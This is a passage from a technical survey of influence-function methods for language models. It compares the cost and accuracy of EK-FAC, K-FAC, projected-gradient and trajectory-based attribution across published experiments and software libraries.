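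A language model might have 32 layers, a width of 4,096 and a feed-forward width of 11,008. Each layer has four attention matrices of 4,096 by 4,096 and three MLP matrices that connect 4,096 units with 11,008. The layers then have 224 matrices, with 6.5 billion weights in total.

K-FAC keeps two square factors per matrix, which hold 33.6 million numbers for an attention matrix and 138 million for an MLP matrix. The total is

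32 × (4 × 33.6 million + 3 × 138 million) ≈ 17.5 billion numbers.

| Item | Numbers | Bytes each | Size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model weights | 6.5 billion | 2 | 13 GB |
| Kronecker factors, or their eigenvectors | 17.5 billion | 4 | 70 GB |
| Corrected eigenvalues | 6.5 billion | 4 | 26 GB |
| Projected gradient of one example, 64 by 64 per matrix | 917,504 | 2 | 1.8 MB |
| Projected gradients of a million examples | 917 billion | 2 | 1.8 TB |
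| Covariance matrices for the projected gradients | 3.8 billion | 4 | 15 GB |

EK-FAC takes 96 GB, more than seven times the size of the model. Some factors are duplicates because several matrices in a layer receive the same activations. Keeping one copy of each saves only 6.4 GB, since two thirds of the factors' 70 GB comes from those with 11,008 rows, and none of those are duplicates. Leaving out attention would save 26 GB.

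Storage for the projected gradients grows with the dataset. At about 52,000 examples they take as much space as EK-FAC's matrices, and at a million they take nineteen times as much. Full-length gradients for a million examples would take 13 petabytes, so EK-FAC users recompute them instead of storing them.

Counting multiplications gives a rough estimate of how long each step takes. For each token, a forward and backward pass takes about three multiplications per weight, or 19 billion. The pass that estimates the Kronecker factors can skip the weight gradients, but it adds one multiplication for every entry in the factors, which brings its total to about 31 billion per token. The pass for the eigenvalue correction takes slightly more. For a sample of 10 million tokens, the two passes together take about 7 × 10^17 multiplications. Decomposing the factors adds less than 1%.

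Scoring a million candidates of 512 tokens takes about 10^19 multiplications, fifteen times as many as all the earlier steps combined. A GPU that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second, counting multiplications and additions separately, would take about 14 hours for each batch of queries. With projected gradients, this 14-hour computation is needed only once. Each later batch requires reading 1.8 TB, which takes ten minutes at 3 GB per second.

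When the dataset is large, most of the compute and storage therefore goes to gradients rather than to the curvature matrix. EK-FAC has to recompute the gradients, while projection has to store and read them.

### Where the time goes in practice

Yu and colleagues timed each stage of EK-FAC while scoring 200 queries on one A100 GPU. They computed gradients only for the 130 million LoRA parameters of their 4-billion-parameter model. In their timing tables, M is the number of candidate documents. The candidates made up the whole fine-tuning set, and the curvature estimate used all of them. These are the times in minutes:

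| Stage | M = 500 | M = 2,500 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Covariance pass for the Kronecker factors | 22 | 94 |
| Eigendecomposition | 5 | 5 |
| Eigenvalue-correction pass | 18 | 74 |
| Scoring with the cross-entropy loss | 87 | 556 |

The decomposition took five minutes for both 500 and 2,500 documents because its running time depends only on the layer widths. Scoring took two thirds of the total time for 500 documents and three quarters for 2,500. The larger run also produced a separate score for every token. Yu and colleagues estimate that scoring would have taken 435 minutes without these per-token scores.

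Some of this time was due to the implementation. The eigenvectors took up 51.5 GB and did not fit in GPU memory beside the other data, so the software read them from the computer's main memory for every batch of documents. It also rotated every document's gradient into the eigenvector basis, which took 76 of the 556 minutes. Rotating the queries back once, after dividing by the eigenvalues, would give the same scores without rotating the documents' gradients.

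Projection was much faster. For 500 documents, one nine-minute pass produced both the compressed gradients and their covariance, and inverting the covariance took seconds. But Yu and colleagues compressed each gradient matrix to 16 by 16, a sixteenth of the size in the budget above.

Li and colleagues measured storage and query time on GPT-2, with 233,000 training examples and a batch of 487 queries:

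| Method | Storage | Time for the batch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EK-FAC | 2.1 GiB | 20 hours |
| Dot product of projected gradients | 575 GiB | 210 seconds |
| LoGra, same projected size | 575 GiB | 211 seconds |
| LoGra, smaller projection | 144 GiB | 56 seconds |
| LoRIF, for speed | 17 GiB | 26 seconds |
| LoRIF, for accuracy | 511 GiB | 287 seconds |

Multiplying by the inverse covariance added about one second to the 210 seconds the dot product took. On a 7-billion-parameter model with 1.6 TiB of stored gradients, it added less than a second to 781 seconds. Once the gradients are on disk, using curvature adds almost no time to a query.

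Loading gradients took 96% of LoGra's 211 seconds. Li and colleagues reduced the total to 11 seconds by storing each projected gradient matrix as the product of two vectors, and to 7 by also replacing the dense covariance with LoRIF's truncated decomposition. This thirtyfold speedup is for a fixed projected size and comes with some loss of accuracy. It is fairer to compare the smaller LoGra with the faster LoRIF, since they were about equally accurate. In that comparison, LoRIF took half the time and used almost 90% less storage.

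EK-FAC's 20 hours amount to about three examples per second, which is slow for a model as small as GPT-2. Liu and colleagues fitted EK-FAC to GPT-2 and scored 512 shorter sequences against 64 queries in 17 seconds, or 30 per second, on a newer GPU. Better software would probably narrow the gap with LoGra. The times for the projected methods also leave out the initial gradient pass over the corpus. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this pass can take substantial compute for models that train for only a few epochs, and they shortened long sequences to reduce it.

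### How much text the estimate needs

The formula's matrix is an average over the whole training set. Yu and colleagues could use the whole set because 500 of their documents contain only about 130,000 tokens. For a pretrained model, analysts generally use a sample, and its size varies widely. Yao and colleagues tried 32 examples before switching methods, while Kreer and colleagues used a million.

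Sindlinger and colleagues drew five million sentences from training corpora of up to 5.6 billion tokens. If sentences averaged 25 tokens, that would be about 2% of the largest corpus. They used the same sentences to estimate the curvature and to search for influential examples, which has the advantage that every candidate is included in the data used for the curvature estimate.

Random matrix theory gives some idea of how large a sample should be. Suppose the true eigenvalues of an activation matrix with p rows all equal 1, and the sample has n independent tokens. By the Marchenko–Pastur law, the estimated eigenvalues then spread between about (1 − √(p/n))² and (1 + √(p/n))². For p = 11,008 this gives:

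| Tokens in the sample | Smallest estimate | Largest estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20,000 | 0.07 | 3.03 |
| 130,000 | 0.50 | 1.67 |
| 1 million | 0.80 | 1.22 |
| 100 million | 0.98 | 1.02 |

With 20,000 tokens the matrix has full rank and can be inverted, but the inverse gives some directions fifteen times their correct weight. Damping limits such errors. Tokens from the same document are correlated, so a real sample has to be larger than the sizes in the table.

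EK-FAC's second pass can correct the bias in the eigenvalues only if it uses different text from the first. On the same text, the average squared activation along each estimated eigenvector equals the biased eigenvalue from the first pass.

By this reasoning, several million tokens from varied documents should be enough for Kronecker factors of this width. A sequence-level gradient covariance needs far more text, because each example contributes one vector instead of one per token. At a projected size of 4,096, the covariance would need about 370,000 examples to match the accuracy that a million tokens give in the table.

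This is a theoretical estimate, and there is little direct evidence for it. Sindlinger and colleagues used one sample size and warn that including the text they left out might have changed their results. Agreement between samples proves little, as Yao and colleagues found with 32 examples. A better test would be to estimate the matrix from samples of increasing size and check each set of scores against retrained models.

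### Four software libraries

Several libraries implement these methods for language models. Kronfluence specialises in K-FAC and EK-FAC, LogIX implements LoGra, and Bergson covers many curvature matrices and runs EK-FAC from a single command. Liu and colleagues developed the newest library, dattri-LLM, and compared it with the other three on H200 GPUs with 141 GB of memory each.

The table shows EK-FAC results for Qwen models. Speed includes the curvature estimate and is for the 3-billion-parameter model on four GPUs, with one query and 512 training sequences of 512 tokens each. Memory is for the same model on one GPU, processing one sequence at a time.

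| Library | Kronecker factors | Sequences per second | Memory | Largest model completed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| dattri-LLM | Compressed to 64 by 64 | 116 | 13 GB | 110 billion parameters |
| LogIX | Compressed to 64 by 64 | 26 | 8 GB | 32 billion |
| Bergson | Full size | 1 | 91 GB | 7 billion |
| Kronfluence | Full size | 1 | 74 GB | 3 billion |

The hundredfold difference in speed between dattri-LLM and the last two libraries comes partly from better software and partly from a coarser approximation. The budget gives 58 GB for this model's factors at four bytes per entry, close to the 62 GB that Kronfluence used for plain K-FAC. Compression makes the factors negligible in size.

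Liu and colleagues also ran the libraries with matching settings on a 410-million-parameter model and 1,024 sequences. With full-size factors, EK-FAC took 223 seconds in dattri-LLM, 278 in Bergson and 347 in Kronfluence. Kronfluence used the least memory of the three. With compressed factors, EK-FAC took 58 seconds in dattri-LLM and 143 in LogIX. dattri-LLM's advantage can be larger on bigger models. With 1.5 billion parameters and full-size factors, EK-FAC took 447 seconds in dattri-LLM and 4,560 in Bergson.

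The 410-million-parameter test also shows how much time curvature adds when there is little data to score. In dattri-LLM, the full-length dot product took 45 seconds, K-FAC took 134 and EK-FAC took 223. With only 1,024 candidates and one query, K-FAC and EK-FAC spent most of their time on the curvature, whereas with a million candidates the curvature takes the smaller share.

dattri-LLM gains some of its speed by choosing, for each layer, whether to keep activations and output gradients as vectors or combine them into the finished gradient. The choice does not change the scores. For a 4,096-by-11,008 layer and 512 tokens, the vectors hold 7.7 million numbers and the gradient holds 45 million. The vectors take less space up to about 3,000 tokens, but the work of comparing two sequences with them grows with the square of the sequence length. The library estimates the resources each option needs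 and picks the one that needs less. In tests of the dot product on sequences of 32 to 512 tokens, always building the gradient took 16% to 50% longer than letting the library choose. At 2,048 tokens, never building it took about 17% longer.

### More queries per pass

Computing a candidate's gradient takes far more work than comparing it with a query, so an analyst should compare each gradient with as many queries as possible before discarding it. In the 32-layer budget, computing the gradient of a 512-token candidate takes 10^13 multiplications, and comparing it with one query takes 6.5 billion. The comparisons would require as much work as the gradient only at about 1,500 queries. When Liu and colleagues increased the number of queries from one to 16 on the 410-million-parameter model, the running time of full-size EK-FAC rose only from 223 to 230 seconds.

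Memory usually sets the limit much sooner. One full-length query gradient for the 32-layer model takes 13 GB, so 80 GB of free memory holds six. On a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, at four bytes per number, dattri-LLM could handle only four of 64 queries at a time on a 183 GB GPU and took 57 minutes to score 512 sequences of 128 tokens. Compressed factors cut this to two minutes.

Compressing query gradients to rank 32, as Grosse and colleagues did, gets around this limit. For the 32-layer model, each compressed query gradient takes 160 MB, so the same 80 GB would hold 500. LoRIF compresses stored training gradients to much lower ranks, which loses more accuracy.

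Batching also requires the analyst to have the queries ready together, so it does little for someone who reads the answer to one question before thinking of the next. It saves less when each token needs its own score, because the comparison must be repeated at every position. In Yu and colleagues' run with 2,500 documents, these comparisons took 374 of the 556 scoring minutes.

### Fewer candidates, more GPUs, fewer bytes

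A fast text search can shorten the list of candidates. Grosse and colleagues used TF-IDF, which scores shared words by how rare they are, and computed gradients only for the sequences that best matched the query. The search takes very little compute. Yu and colleagues ran BM25, a similar formula, on 5,000 documents in about six seconds on an ordinary processor, while they estimate that a GPU job computing EK-FAC scores under two losses took 30 hours. But a word search discards influential text that shares no vocabulary with the query, such as a translation, and the discarded text never gets an influence score.

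Random sampling avoids that bias but misses most individual examples. A 2% sample contains on average two of the hundred most influential texts. Such a sample is enough to learn what kind of text matters, but not to find a particular source. When Sindlinger and colleagues studied individual facts, they kept a random base of five million sentences and added the sentences relevant to each fact.

*Sharding* splits one model across several GPUs. It is necessary when the weights don't fit on one GPU. A 72-billion-parameter model, for example, needs 145 GB at two bytes per weight. LogIX keeps a full copy of the model on every GPU and stopped at 32 billion parameters. With sharding and compressed factors, dattri-LLM ran EK-FAC on a 110-billion-parameter model at 5.6 sequences per second, compared with 6.9 for the dot product.

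Sharding splits the memory across GPUs but does not reduce the total computation. At 5.6 sequences per second, those four GPUs would take 50 hours to process a million sequences and 11 years to process a trillion tokens. Omitting curvature would only reduce the 11 years to nine.

Lower numerical precision cuts storage roughly in half. Yu and colleagues compared EK-FAC rankings of 100 documents computed from query gradients stored at two and at four bytes per number, and found an average rank correlation of 0.9999. They still used eight-byte numbers for the eigendecomposition, where rounding can destroy small eigenvalues. For example, the matrix [1, 0.999; 0.999, 1] has eigenvalues 1.999 and 0.001. The two-byte format common in machine learning rounds 0.999 to 1, which makes the smaller eigenvalue zero and the matrix singular.

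### Collecting the covariance during training

Training already computes the activations and output gradients that K-FAC needs, then discards them. *Traceprop* (Nautival, 2026) presents software that compresses them as they are computed. During the ordinary backward pass, it stores a projected gradient for each example and accumulates two small Kronecker factors per layer.

Nautival measured how much this slowed the LoRA fine-tuning of Pythia language models on an A100, compared with running LogIX during training:

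| Software | Extra time, 1 billion parameters | Extra time, 6.9 billion parameters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Traceprop | 2.6% | 11.3% |
| LogIX with random projection | 10.7% | 27.0% |
| LogIX with its default projection | 147.9% | Not tested |

By default, LogIX chooses its projection from the leading directions of the data, so it first needs a separate pass to estimate full-size covariances. That pass took 1.38 times as long as ordinary training on the same data, not far from the 1.6 estimated from the budget's multiplication counts. Traceprop's covariance added only 1.7%, because it used compressed vectors of eight numbers.

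The overhead grew with model size, and Nautival found no explanation for the increase. The larger model also ran at a lower numerical precision, so the two measurements do not establish a trend. All the figures come from LoRA fine-tuning, and it is unknown whether they hold for full pretraining.

Statistics collected this way have to be gathered during training, so the method must be chosen before training starts and cannot be used on a finished model. It also records gradients while the parameters are still changing, whereas the influence formula uses the final parameter values. Nautival compared the two in a single run and found similar quality, but did not test whether the difference was statistically significant.

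Collecting the covariance during training may save little, because a separate pass over a 1% sample would add about 1.6% to training compute, roughly what Traceprop's covariance added. Traceprop's larger benefit is that it stores a gradient for every example without a second pass over the corpus, but those gradients take up space. If the 32-layer model trained on a trillion tokens in sequences of 512, they would take 56 TB when compressed to 8 by 8 per matrix, or 3.6 petabytes at 64 by 64.

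## Does a more faithful matrix give more accurate scores?

Researchers who develop better curvature approximations rely on an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. With the exact Hessian, the influence formula predicts what retraining without an example would do.
2. Errors in the matrix cause much of the inaccuracy in practical scores.
3. A closer approximation to the matrix will therefore give more accurate scores.

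Koh and Liang confirmed that the influence formula predicts the effect of removing training examples in logistic regression. For deep networks, it predicts the effect of removing half the data moderately well, but the effect of removing one example badly. Where the formula is wrong, a more faithful matrix brings the score closer to the formula's value, but not necessarily to the true effect. The benefit also depends on how faithfulness is measured, because an approximation can have smaller errors in its entries and still have a less accurate inverse, which is what the formula uses.

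ASTRA gives the most direct evidence that a more faithful matrix gives more accurate scores, since it raised the LDS above EK-FAC's in almost every test with the same damping. But because that comparison starts from the Gauss-Newton matrix G, it cannot measure how much accuracy is lost by replacing the Hessian with G, or by each later simplification. Measuring those losses requires a network small enough that the exact matrix can be inverted.

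### Exact Hessians on small networks

Hong and colleagues trained small perceptrons on 1,617 images of handwritten digits, each 8 by 8 pixels. One network has eight layers of 16 units and about 3,000 parameters, so its Hessian has only about nine million entries. They compared five matrices, each a simplification of the one before: the Hessian, G, G without the entries between layers, EK-FAC and K-FAC. In each setting they drew 100 random halves of the training set and trained 50 models on each half, for a total of 5,000 training runs.

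They also measured the error of each matrix separately from its scores. They multiplied a training gradient v by the approximate inverse and then by the exact Hessian, which would return v if the inverse were exact. The error is the squared length of the difference between the result and v, divided by the squared length of v.

The LDS generally followed the order listed above, with the Hessian and G close together, and matrices with larger errors had a lower LDS. For these networks, a more faithful matrix gave more accurate influence scores.

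Hong and colleagues then divided the whole gap between the Hessian and K-FAC among the four steps. These are the percentages for the eight-layer network after 10, 100 and 1,000 epochs:

| Step | Error, 10 | Error, 100 | Error, 1,000 | LDS loss, 10 | LDS loss, 100 | LDS loss, 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hessian to G | 3.5 | 2.6 | 0.04 | 71.6 | 19.4 | 5.2 |
| Drop entries between layers | 6.7 | 12.6 | 8.3 | 13.1 | 26.3 | 47.0 |
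| Replace each block with EK-FAC | 29.6 | 26.8 | 50.7 | −2.3 | 30.4 | 8.7 |
| EK-FAC to K-FAC | 60.2 | 58.1 | 41.0 | 17.6 | 24.0 | 39.2 |

The negative entry means the LDS rose slightly at that step. Each column adds up to 100, so the LDS figures are shares of the total drop in LDS, not points of LDS, although the paper's text once describes the 71.6 as percentage points.

A step's share of the error is a poor guide to its share of the lost accuracy. After 10 epochs, replacing the Hessian with G added only 3.5% of the error but caused 72% of the LDS loss. The model still made large errors on the training data then, so the residual R, which G leaves out, was large. R shrank as training went on, and by 1,000 epochs the same step hardly mattered.

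Part of the mismatch probably arises because the error measure depends on scale and the LDS does not. If an approximation equals a third of the Hessian, its inverse is three times too large and has an error of 4, but it still ranks every example correctly. Replacing the inverse with a matrix of zeros would give an error of only 1, but every example would score zero, so the scores couldn't rank them.

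The step from EK-FAC to K-FAC accounts for more than half the error in five of the eight settings tested. Its share of the drop in LDS ranges from 18% to 46%, so it doesn't account for most of the lost accuracy in any setting. The paper's abstract, however, attributes most of the error and most of the lost accuracy to K-FAC's eigenvalues.

Every approximation got worse as networks got deeper. The entries between layers made up more of G, and K-FAC's eigenvectors, which EK-FAC shares, matched the true ones less closely. With one hidden layer of 16 units, dropping the entries between layers caused 9% of the LDS loss, compared with about a quarter at depths of four and eight. I would not rely on any single percentage, because dropping those entries caused 47% of the loss with one hidden layer of 32 units.

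The shares also don't measure the size of the gap. After 1,000 epochs the five matrices had similar LDS values, so 39% of the loss at that stage may be small.

Two features of the experiment limit what it implies for language models. First, the networks had no attention layers or shared weights, which is where Kronecker approximations work least well. Second, Hong and colleagues replaced damping, which they argued would bias the comparison between matrices, with a pseudo-inverse that ignores eigenvalues smaller than 0.0001 in size. With that threshold, an eigenvalue of 0.00011 gets a weight of about 9,100 and an eigenvalue of 0.00009 gets zero, so a tiny error near the threshold can change a score completely. They did not test other thresholds. Practical methods add damping, which makes the inverse much less sensitive to errors in small eigenvalues, so the experiment may well overstate how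 much a poor matrix reduces accuracy in ordinary use.

In the LoRIF experiments on GPT-2, a larger model, adding a covariance matrix to the projected dot product raised the LDS more than fivefold. This is at least roughly consistent with a more faithful matrix giving more accurate scores.

### Language models trained without the target data

Sindlinger and colleagues tested influence scores on GPT-2-type models that they pretrained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. For each of four grammatical phenomena, they used a parser to find the training sentences that contained it. They then trained one model on the full corpus and another on the corpus without those sentences.

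For reflexive pronouns, one of the phenomena tested, the model is correct if it gives "the boy hurt himself" a higher probability than "the boy hurt herself". With 5.6 billion tokens, the full model was correct on 75.0% of pairs and the filtered model on 49.9%, about chance. Sindlinger and colleagues kept only the pairs that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong, so there was good reason to think the full model had learned the answer from the removed sentences.

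They then scored five million training sentences on each pair, subtracting the score for the wrong sentence from the score for the right one. They measured success by the share of the ten highest-scoring sentences that contained the phenomenon. They ran the same test on facts, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland, after removing sentences that mention both entities.

K-FAC did best on all four grammatical phenomena, and TrackStar did best on facts, with K-FAC close behind. Gradient similarity without any curvature was consistently the weakest. Success rates also varied widely between tasks. The best method reached 86% for phrases such as "there are few cars" but only 30% for reflexives and at most 35% for facts. BM25, the word-search formula, found the reflexives perfectly because the two sentences in each pair differ in exactly the word to search for.

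TrackStar's lead on facts doesn't necessarily mean that its matrix is closer to the Hessian. Its covariance is partly fitted to the queries, which helps when they share a template, as the factual queries did. K-FAC's lead on grammar is also hard to attribute to one cause. Sindlinger and colleagues estimated K-FAC's factors from full-size activations and output gradients, with sampled labels, whereas TrackStar's covariance came from compressed gradients with actual labels. K-FAC might have done better because it applied the curvature before compression could mix sharp and flat directions.

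The correction that turns K-FAC into EK-FAC made almost no difference. This table gives the share of correct sentences in the top ten, in percent, from a smaller run with 500,000 candidates per phenomenon:

| Method | Reflexives | "There are" | Question word order | Words such as "anymore" | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EK-FAC, curvature then projection | 37.3 | 90.0 | 48.1 | 48.8 | 56.1 |
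| K-FAC, curvature then projection | 37.6 | 88.8 | 48.1 | 49.1 | 55.9 |
| K-FAC, both in one step | 33.6 | 86.5 | 46.8 | 49.4 | 54.1 |

The last row shows the version used in the main experiments, which folds the curvature into the projection matrices. This is faster, but it rules out the eigenvalue correction and requires separate damping for each Kronecker factor. It also reduced accuracy more than skipping the correction alone did.

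### Why the eigenvalue correction mattered in one study only

Hong and colleagues found that correcting the eigenvalues helped, but Sindlinger and colleagues found that it made little difference. Several differences between the experiments could explain the disagreement, and no one has yet separated their effects.

Damping is a likely reason that a more faithful matrix can make little difference to the scores. Suppose a direction has a true eigenvalue of 0.001 and K-FAC estimates it as 0.01. Without damping, the correct weight is 1,000, but K-FAC gives 100. With damping of 0.1 added to each eigenvalue, the weights are 9.9 and 9.1. Sindlinger and colleagues used damping throughout, and their K-FAC and EK-FAC scores had a rank correlation of at least 0.97.

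They also rescaled every gradient to length 1 after applying the curvature, which removes any error that makes all of an example's scores too large or too small. As a side effect, 22% of the top sentences in the factual test were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", in which a single name makes up much of the text.

The two measures of success also test different things. The LDS adds up the scores of hundreds of examples, so it depends on their relative sizes throughout the ranking, while a top-ten test ignores everything below tenth place. The top-ten test also counts a sentence as an error if it lacks the phenomenon, even if that sentence influenced the model. "The boy hurt his knee" contains no reflexive, but it may well help a model learn that "himself" goes with "boy", and many of the supposed errors were sentences of this kind. Retraining showed that the removed sentences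 mattered as a group, but not that removing the ten highest-scoring sentences would matter more than removing any other ten.

How the software handled the gradients changed the scores much more than the eigenvalue correction did. In a check on 16 query pairs per phenomenon, Sindlinger and colleagues compared the compressed versions with one that keeps training gradients at full length and reduces only the query gradients to rank 32. Rank correlations between the compressed versions' scores and the full-length version's ranged from 0.20 to 0.75. The full-length version was never the most accurate, though it trailed by at most six points. Sixteen pairs are too few to rank the methods, but since two implementations of the same curvature approximation can have a correlation of only 0.20, small differences between methods may not come from the matrix.

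### Changing the loss instead of the matrix

Yu and colleagues got much larger improvements by changing other parts of the calculation. Their model had learned invented facts, so they knew which documents taught each one. In one task, documents describe a new function that always returns the same new symbol, and the query asks for the function's output. If N documents describe the function, recall is the share of them that a method ranks in its top N. A harder version adds short distractors that copy the wording of the query and end in the right answer but name a different function.

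One of their two changes to the scores was to replace the cross-entropy gradient of each training token with the gradient of its log-odds, as TRAK does before it converts back. This removes the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives the token. Once the model has learned a fact, that factor shrinks the gradient of the token that states it almost to zero. With cross-entropy, one document ranked 1,499th out of 1,500, and its highest-scoring tokens were the names of items unrelated to the answer. Switching to log-odds raised it to 12th.

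The other change was to score each document by the average of its ten highest-scoring tokens instead of all of them. The table gives recall before and after both changes, averaged over different numbers of documents per fact:

| Method | Uses curvature | Before | After | Before, with distractors | After, with distractors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient dot product | No | 0.07 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.99 |
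| EK-FAC | Yes | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.06 | 1.00 |
| Projected dot product | No | 0.04 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.93 |
| LoGra | Yes | 0.08 | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.74 |
| TrackStar | Yes | 0.14 | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.13 |

Averaged over these tasks and a third one about sorting rules, the gains ranged from 35 points for TrackStar to 72 for the dot product. The gains cannot be due to a better matrix, because the dot product has no matrix and Yu and colleagues kept the matrices of EK-FAC, LoGra and TrackStar unchanged when they switched the loss. After the changes, LoGra did worse than the dot product of the same projected gradients, so its curvature correction made its scores worse.

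On the original scores, however, EK-FAC did much better than the dot product, and I think the logistic example with memorised labels explains part of this. In that example, p is 0.99, the Fisher information is 0.0099, and the loss gradient has size 0.01. Dividing the gradient by the Fisher information gives about 1, which is the size of the log-odds gradient. An accurate inverse therefore restores the memorised directions that the cross-entropy loss shrinks, and switching to log-odds has the same effect without an inverse.

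Yu and colleagues fitted EK-FAC to gradients with actual labels and used almost no damping. In the example, that means dividing by 0.0001, which boosts the memorised direction a hundred times more than the Fisher information would. Such a boost is at least consistent with another of their results. When they kept the cross-entropy loss but averaged only the best tokens, EK-FAC's recall with distractors rose from 0.06 to 0.87, while every other method stayed at or below 0.22.

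Whether scores are summed or averaged over tokens can affect accuracy more than the choice of matrix does. Distractors are about 12 tokens long and the real documents about 250, so dividing a document's score by its length favours the distractors. With log-odds gradients and all tokens included, Yu and colleagues found that the dot product had a recall of 0.05 when they averaged over tokens and 0.85 when they summed.

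The sorting-rule task was harder for every gradient method, but those that used curvature kept their advantage. Together, the two changes raised the dot product from 0.04 to 0.31 and EK-FAC from 0.19 to 0.55.

Recall of known documents is still not the quantity that the influence formula estimates. If fifty documents teach the same fact, removing one of them may change nothing, and a method that gives it a low score could be right. Yu and colleagues therefore also ran a retraining test on an existing benchmark of factual statements. They removed the documents that each method ranked highest, retrained the model, and measured how far its accuracy fell. A larger fall means that the method found documents the model really needed. At the largest number of removals, averaged over eight retraining seeds, the falls were:

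| Method | Original score | With log-odds and the ten best tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient dot product | 7% | 23% |
| EK-FAC | 30% | 46% |

EK-FAC adds 23 points under either scoring, and the new scoring adds 16 with or without EK-FAC. On this test, then, curvature helped somewhat more than the change of loss, and the two gains were additive. The recall results alone would have suggested that the matrix doesn't matter once the loss is right.

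### Evidence that curvature makes no difference

In a well-known paper, *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024; not the group that developed LoRIF) concluded that influence functions perform poorly in most settings. They fine-tuned Llama 2 and Mistral models with LoRA and tested whether the scores could identify harmful training examples, examples of the same class as the query, or examples containing the same hidden trigger phrase.

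These are some of their accuracies for Llama 2, where the top-ranked example counts as correct if it belongs to the expected group:

| Method | Harmful examples, 8% of the data | Emotion classes | Arithmetic problems |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient dot product | 0.1% | 26.7% | 98.0% |
| LiSSA | 0.3% | 27.2% | 98.0% |
| DataInf | 7.3% | 33.2% | 99.0% |
| Similarity of internal activations | 97.7% | 88.5% | 100% |

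LiSSA gave nearly the same results as the dot product almost everywhere. Li and colleagues explain this with a theorem: if the Hessian has low rank, the damped inverse (H + λI)⁻¹ is close to I/λ, with a difference of about ‖H‖/λ², where ‖H‖ is the largest absolute eigenvalue. But that difference is small compared with 1/λ only if λ is much larger than ‖H‖. If ‖H‖ = 100 and λ = 0.1, the formula gives a difference of 10,000, while 1/λ is 10. Low rank does make the inverse equal to 1/λ in most directions, but training gradients tend to lie in the few directions with curvature, where the inverse can be very different.

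A simpler explanation is that the two curvature methods barely used the curvature, since both can stay close to a dot product. Li and colleagues did not test EK-FAC or any other method that estimates the matrix well. Their results are good evidence against the low-compute approximations available for LoRA models at the time, but not much evidence about how well an accurate matrix would have worked.

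They also object, more fundamentally, that parameter changes do not track behaviour. They infer this because fine-tuning on harmful examples moved the parameters as far as fine-tuning on harmless ones, a distance of 0.13, but only the harmful examples made the model comply with most dangerous requests. However, an influence score multiplies the parameter change by the query gradient, so two changes of equal length can have entirely different effects on a query if their directions differ.

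Activation similarity succeeded in earlier tests but has not in newer ones. Yu and colleagues found that it retrieved only 10% of the relevant documents in the function task and none when they added distractors. Harmful requests resemble one another, so similarity probably found them easily in the 2024 tests. It may also have found influential examples, since models fine-tuned on the subsets it selected did better on two of the three classification tasks than models fine-tuned on subsets chosen by influence scores.

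According to Sindlinger and colleagues, Jaburi and colleagues (2025) often got equally good results from EK-FAC and the identity matrix when they used attribution to counter misbehaviour that a model had picked up in fine-tuning. The evidence for fine-tuned models is mixed, since curvature helped a great deal in the retraining test by Yu and colleagues but apparently not at all in some other cases.

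### Curvature at the end of training, or along the way

Whichever matrix it uses, the formula relies only on the final parameters, but most large models stop training well before they reach a minimum. An example's effect on the model depends on when it was used in training, the learning rate at that step, and the curvature during all later steps. If the final curvature doesn't capture these effects, estimating it more accurately may not improve the scores much.

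The earlier recursion, in which each training step turns an example's effect r into (1 − ησ)r + ηg, illustrates this. Suppose that g stays at 1, the learning rate η is 0.01, and the curvature σ is 1 for the first 10,000 steps. Then r settles at 1. If the curvature then drops to 0.01 for a final 1,000 steps, the old effect shrinks to 0.90, the new steps add 9.5, and r ends at about 10.4. The influence formula divides g by the final curvature, which gives 100. Adding damping of 1/(ηT), where T is the total number of steps, reduces this only to about 52.

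*Trajectory-based* methods follow the training run. SOURCE, which Bae, Lin and colleagues introduced in 2024, divides the run into a few segments and treats the learning rate and the curvature as constant within each. Within each segment, it replaces the weight 1/σ with the earlier formula for a run that ends too soon, and it shrinks the effects of previous segments as later training would. In the example above, two segments would give the right answer. SOURCE still needs a curvature matrix for every segment, so the work on approximations remains useful.

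MAGIC (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) avoids the averaging by differentiating through the entire training run. AdamW-influence (Deng and colleagues, 2026) also follows the run, and accounts for how the AdamW optimiser rescales gradients and carries momentum between steps. Neither method needs the inverse of a curvature matrix.

Liu and colleagues tested AdamW-influence and MAGIC with dattri-LLM and Bergson. They trained GPT-2 further on 512 short sequences of Wikipedia text, then repeated the run 50 times, each time leaving out one sequence and keeping everything else fixed. For 64 held-out sequences, they compared the predicted changes in loss with the actual ones. The average rank correlation was 0.845 for AdamW-influence and 0.833 for MAGIC, which took longer.

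These figures are very high for removing a single example. LoRIF, which uses curvature at the final parameters, reached 0.397 in its own leave-one-out test on GPT-2. But the tests differ, and the replay test suits trajectory methods especially well. With batches of 32, the run lasted only 16 steps, so the parameters had no time to converge in most directions and the inverse curvature could have little effect. Replaying the run with the same data order also removes the randomness that makes most leave-one-out tests unreliable. A method can predict the results of this run almost perfectly and still predict those of a fresh training run poorly.

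SOURCE, which follows the training run, did not improve retrieval either. On Yu and colleagues' original function task, its recall was 0.23, compared with 0.59 for EK-FAC, although SOURCE used heavily compressed gradients and EK-FAC did not.

Trajectory methods also need a record of the training run, and often the ability to repeat it. Sindlinger and colleagues left SOURCE and MAGIC out of their comparison because neither scales well to many queries. Liu and colleagues reduced the work for AdamW-influence by keeping only a random subset of gradient entries in each layer. Increasing the subset from 512 entries to 8,192 made the scores more accurate on all three models they tested, the largest with 7 billion parameters, but took two to three times as long. If a model is published without its checkpoints or training order, an analyst has only the final parameters and must again choose between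 curvature matrices.
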